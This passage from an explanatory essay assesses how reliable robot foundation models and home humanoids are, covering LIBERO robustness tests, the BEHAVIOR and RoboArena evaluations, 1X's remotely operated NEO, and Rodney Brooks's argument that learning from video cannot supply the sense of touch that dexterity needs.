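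Rewording the instruction did comparatively little harm, but further tests suggested that this was because models often ignored the instruction altogether. In much of LIBERO, the starting scene reveals which task the robot is supposed to do, so a network can learn to go by the scene alone. Black and colleagues guarded against this kind of shortcut by putting the requested object farther away.

LIBERO-PRO, by Xueyang Zhou and colleagues, appeared in the same month and tested this more directly. Models still made a grasping motion when the researchers replaced the target object with an irrelevant one, and the robot's movements stayed the same when the instruction was gibberish. Models that had scored above 90% on the original tasks fell to 0% under some of the changes.

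These results strongly support the first premise of the dead-end argument, that a restricted system relies on fixed regularities. They are weaker evidence about robots such as π0.5, because the last stage of training fitted the tested models to a small set of nearly identical scenes. Training data from a hundred homes shows tables from many more angles. When Fei and colleagues trained one model on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, its success rate with changed camera angles rose from about 56% to 93%, but its success rate with changed starting positions stayed at about 30%.

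Zheng (2026), in *Intent-driven embodied artificial intelligence*, argues that current robots adapt poorly outside their training because they learn correlations and do not explicitly represent what a person wants and why. Zheng proposes adding such a representation, along with limits on how the robot may achieve the person's goal. This might help with an instruction such as "leave Grandma's cup", but it's hard to see how it would help with a moved camera. The changes that hurt π0 most in LIBERO-Plus affected how it saw the scene and moved its arm, not the purpose of the task.

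### Long chores and outside testers

The BEHAVIOR Challenge of 2025, organised by researchers at Stanford, used longer simulated chores. Many of the 50 chores required the robot to move between rooms, open containers and use both arms. The organisers supplied 200 demonstrations of each chore, 10,000 in total. The winning team adapted π0.5 and scored 26%, including partial credit.

That score is low for chores the robot had seen people do 200 times. The winning team had even simplified the problem by giving the network a code for each of the 50 chores instead of an instruction in words. A robot may do worse in a simulator than in a real home, for instance if simulated objects slip more easily than real ones. But the result is consistent with the arithmetic of compounding error, and it is a better guide to reliability than a video of a single successful run.

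RoboArena, also from 2025, compares models on real robots. Testers at seven universities used the same type of robot arm but chose their own tasks and surroundings. For each task, a tester ran two models without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. The organisers used more than 600 of these comparisons to rank seven models, and a version of π0 came first. Some of the organisers also work at Physical Intelligence, π0's developer, but this is unlikely to have affected the result because the testing was blind.

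The testers chose the tasks, so developers could not prepare for them, which is a big advantage over LIBERO. But a ranking only compares models with each other, so even the best one may not be good enough for a household. A group at the University of Pennsylvania, one of the RoboArena sites, ran the leading version of π0 more than 300 times on tasks the group chose. On average, the robot got about 42% of the way through a task. It often handled objects it had never seen sensibly, but it sometimes froze halfway, and small changes in the wording of an instruction could greatly affect its performance.

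These tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so models from late 2026 may score higher. Outsiders have not run a comparable blind test of Helix 2.5 or π0.7, and the companies' own results can't substitute for one.

### Coffee for a tired host

A language model can also write the robot's program instead of controlling its movements directly. Mon-Williams, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied large language models enable robots to complete complex tasks*, did this with GPT-4 and a single robot arm. A person told the robot that they were tired and had friends coming for cake, and asked for a hot drink and a plate decorated with an animal. GPT-4 chose coffee and divided the job into finding a mug, scooping the coffee, pouring the water and drawing on the plate.

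For each part, the program searched a library of example code that the researchers had written for movements such as pouring, scooping, handing things over and opening doors. GPT-4 adapted the examples and sent the resulting code to the arm. A depth camera located the objects, and a wrist sensor measured force. The arm could track the mug if somebody moved it. When the camera couldn't see the water, the arm could use the change in weight to estimate how much it had poured.

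The force sensor worked fairly well. At a slow tilt, the pouring error was about 5.4 grams per 100 grams of water, but faster pouring was much less accurate because the calculation assumed the liquid was nearly at rest. Vision was a bigger weakness. The program always recognised the white cup when it was in full view, and about 90% of the time when something hid 20 to 30% of it, but only about 20% of the time when 80 to 90% was hidden. The robot's own hand sometimes hid an object. The program also confused objects with similar shapes.

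The library made GPT-4's plans more accurate. On 80 requests, the program scored 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1 for keeping to the facts when it looked up the relevant examples, and 0.74 when it received the whole library at once. However, another language model had written these requests to match the tasks in the library.

This robot's user can phrase a request in almost any way, and the robot can cope if a mug moves in the middle of the job. But the researchers supplied its basic movements, as Shakey's engineers did. If a request needed a movement they had not supplied, such as wringing out a cloth, GPT-4 would have to invent it. The study's title calls the surroundings "unpredictable", which describes the mug's location much better than the kind of job.

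### What a household can buy

Most robots that work by themselves in large numbers of homes are still vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, which need very little of the skill described here. The best-known humanoid offered for homes is NEO, from the Californian company 1X. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* gives the price as $20,000, or $499 a month, with the first American deliveries planned for 2026 and other countries from 2027. 1X says NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and that owners can book a remote expert to supervise it for unfamiliar or complicated jobs.

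On video, a remotely operated robot can look exactly like an autonomous one. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried the NEO robot in October 2025, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled everything she saw it do, and it took about five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. This was evidence that the robot's body could load a dishwasher slowly, but it did not test whether the software could do so by itself. The software has had a year to improve since then, but no independent test has yet shown how much NEO does autonomously in its owners' homes.

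| Robot | Work reported | Control | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5's wheeled robot, 2025 | Tidying in three unfamiliar homes | Autonomous | Its developers |
| NEO, October 2025 | Fetching a drink, loading a dishwasher | Remote operator | A journalist |
| Figure's humanoid, September 2026 | 56% of runs at three chores in 30 unfamiliar homes | Autonomous, with any safety intervention counted as a failure | Its developers |
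| NEO, as sold in 2026 | Basic chores, with help for harder ones | Partly autonomous, partly remote | Its maker |

Waymo's remote staff give guidance when a car requests it, whereas NEO's operator can move the robot's arms. A family that uses NEO's remote operation has in effect hired a person who can see into the house. The service may be good value, and 1X can use the recordings as training data, but it doesn't show what the software can do on its own.

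Humanoid robots have more of a track record in factories than in homes. BMW reports that an earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts at its plant in South Carolina in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. The plant had added safety barriers and partitions for it, and the robot's job was always to fetch a part and place it for welding. Figure cautions that its Helix 2.5 results don't mean the company has solved general humanoid robotics.

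### Brooks on touch

In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that today's humanoids will not become dexterous by learning from videos. He wrote that machine learning succeeded with speech, pictures and text because people had long had ways to record them, but nobody has a comparable way to record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment he described, a person picked up and lit a match in a few seconds, but took about four times as long with numb fingertips.

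A video of somebody opening a jar shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they squeeze or when the lid begins to slip. If that information is essential, more video won't supply it. Brooks's argument is therefore a version of the third premise, applied to touch, which is missing from the data entirely.

However, the match experiment supports only the weaker claim that touch made the job faster, not that it was necessary, because the person with numb fingers did light the match. The π0.5 robots made beds and put away dishes with only cameras and information about their own joints and movement. But these jobs are forgiving, and a clumsy grip that does a pillow no harm might break a wet wine glass.

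Researchers quoted in the Deccan Herald reply that they can add touch sensors or use the internal data a robot collects while a person controls it remotely. Figure already includes fingertip touch sensors and palm cameras among the network's inputs, according to *Introducing Helix 02*, and so partly concedes Brooks's point. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that a humanoid learned to navigate using only videos of people, but navigation depends much less on touch than handling fragile objects such as eggs does.

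Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, replies that general-purpose robots can be valuable without human-level dexterity. His reply disputes only whether Brooks's argument about touch means the business will fail, not the argument itself. He is probably right about handling laundry baskets and toys, but the reply is less convincing for a robot that its makers advertise as able to do whatever a person does.

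Brooks also objects on safety grounds. A walking robot needs powerful motors to keep its balance, and when it falls, those motors and its weight can injure anybody nearby. More data about handling towels would not remove that danger. 1X says that NEO's mechanisms make it uniquely safe around people. Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM International doesn't consider humanoids inherently unsafe, but says they need clear guidelines, and calls remotely operated ones in homes "new territory".

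Brooks expects that within 15 years today's humanoids will be gone and mostly forgotten, and investors will have lost a lot of money. He thinks the robots people call humanoids by then will have wheels and several arms, and will do particular jobs. In January 2026 he added that robots in actual use would still have "pathetic" dexterity compared with human hands beyond 2036. Figure, by contrast, says it has found a scaling law for transferring skills from people to robots, which implies that its robots will succeed more often in unfamiliar homes as it collects more video. Elon Musk expects Tesla's humanoid to be an excellent surgeon and to do perhaps five times as much work in a year as a person.

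Chores that people do largely by feel would test these predictions better than tidying toys, which both sides could expect robots to improve at. Examples are buttoning a child's coat, finding a key at the bottom of a bag and washing a thin glass. If robots trained mostly on video improve at these chores as quickly as they have at folding towels, Brooks is wrong about touch. If they stall until somebody finds a way to record touch, he is right about what the data lack, though a robot with better fingers might still prove him wrong about humanoids.
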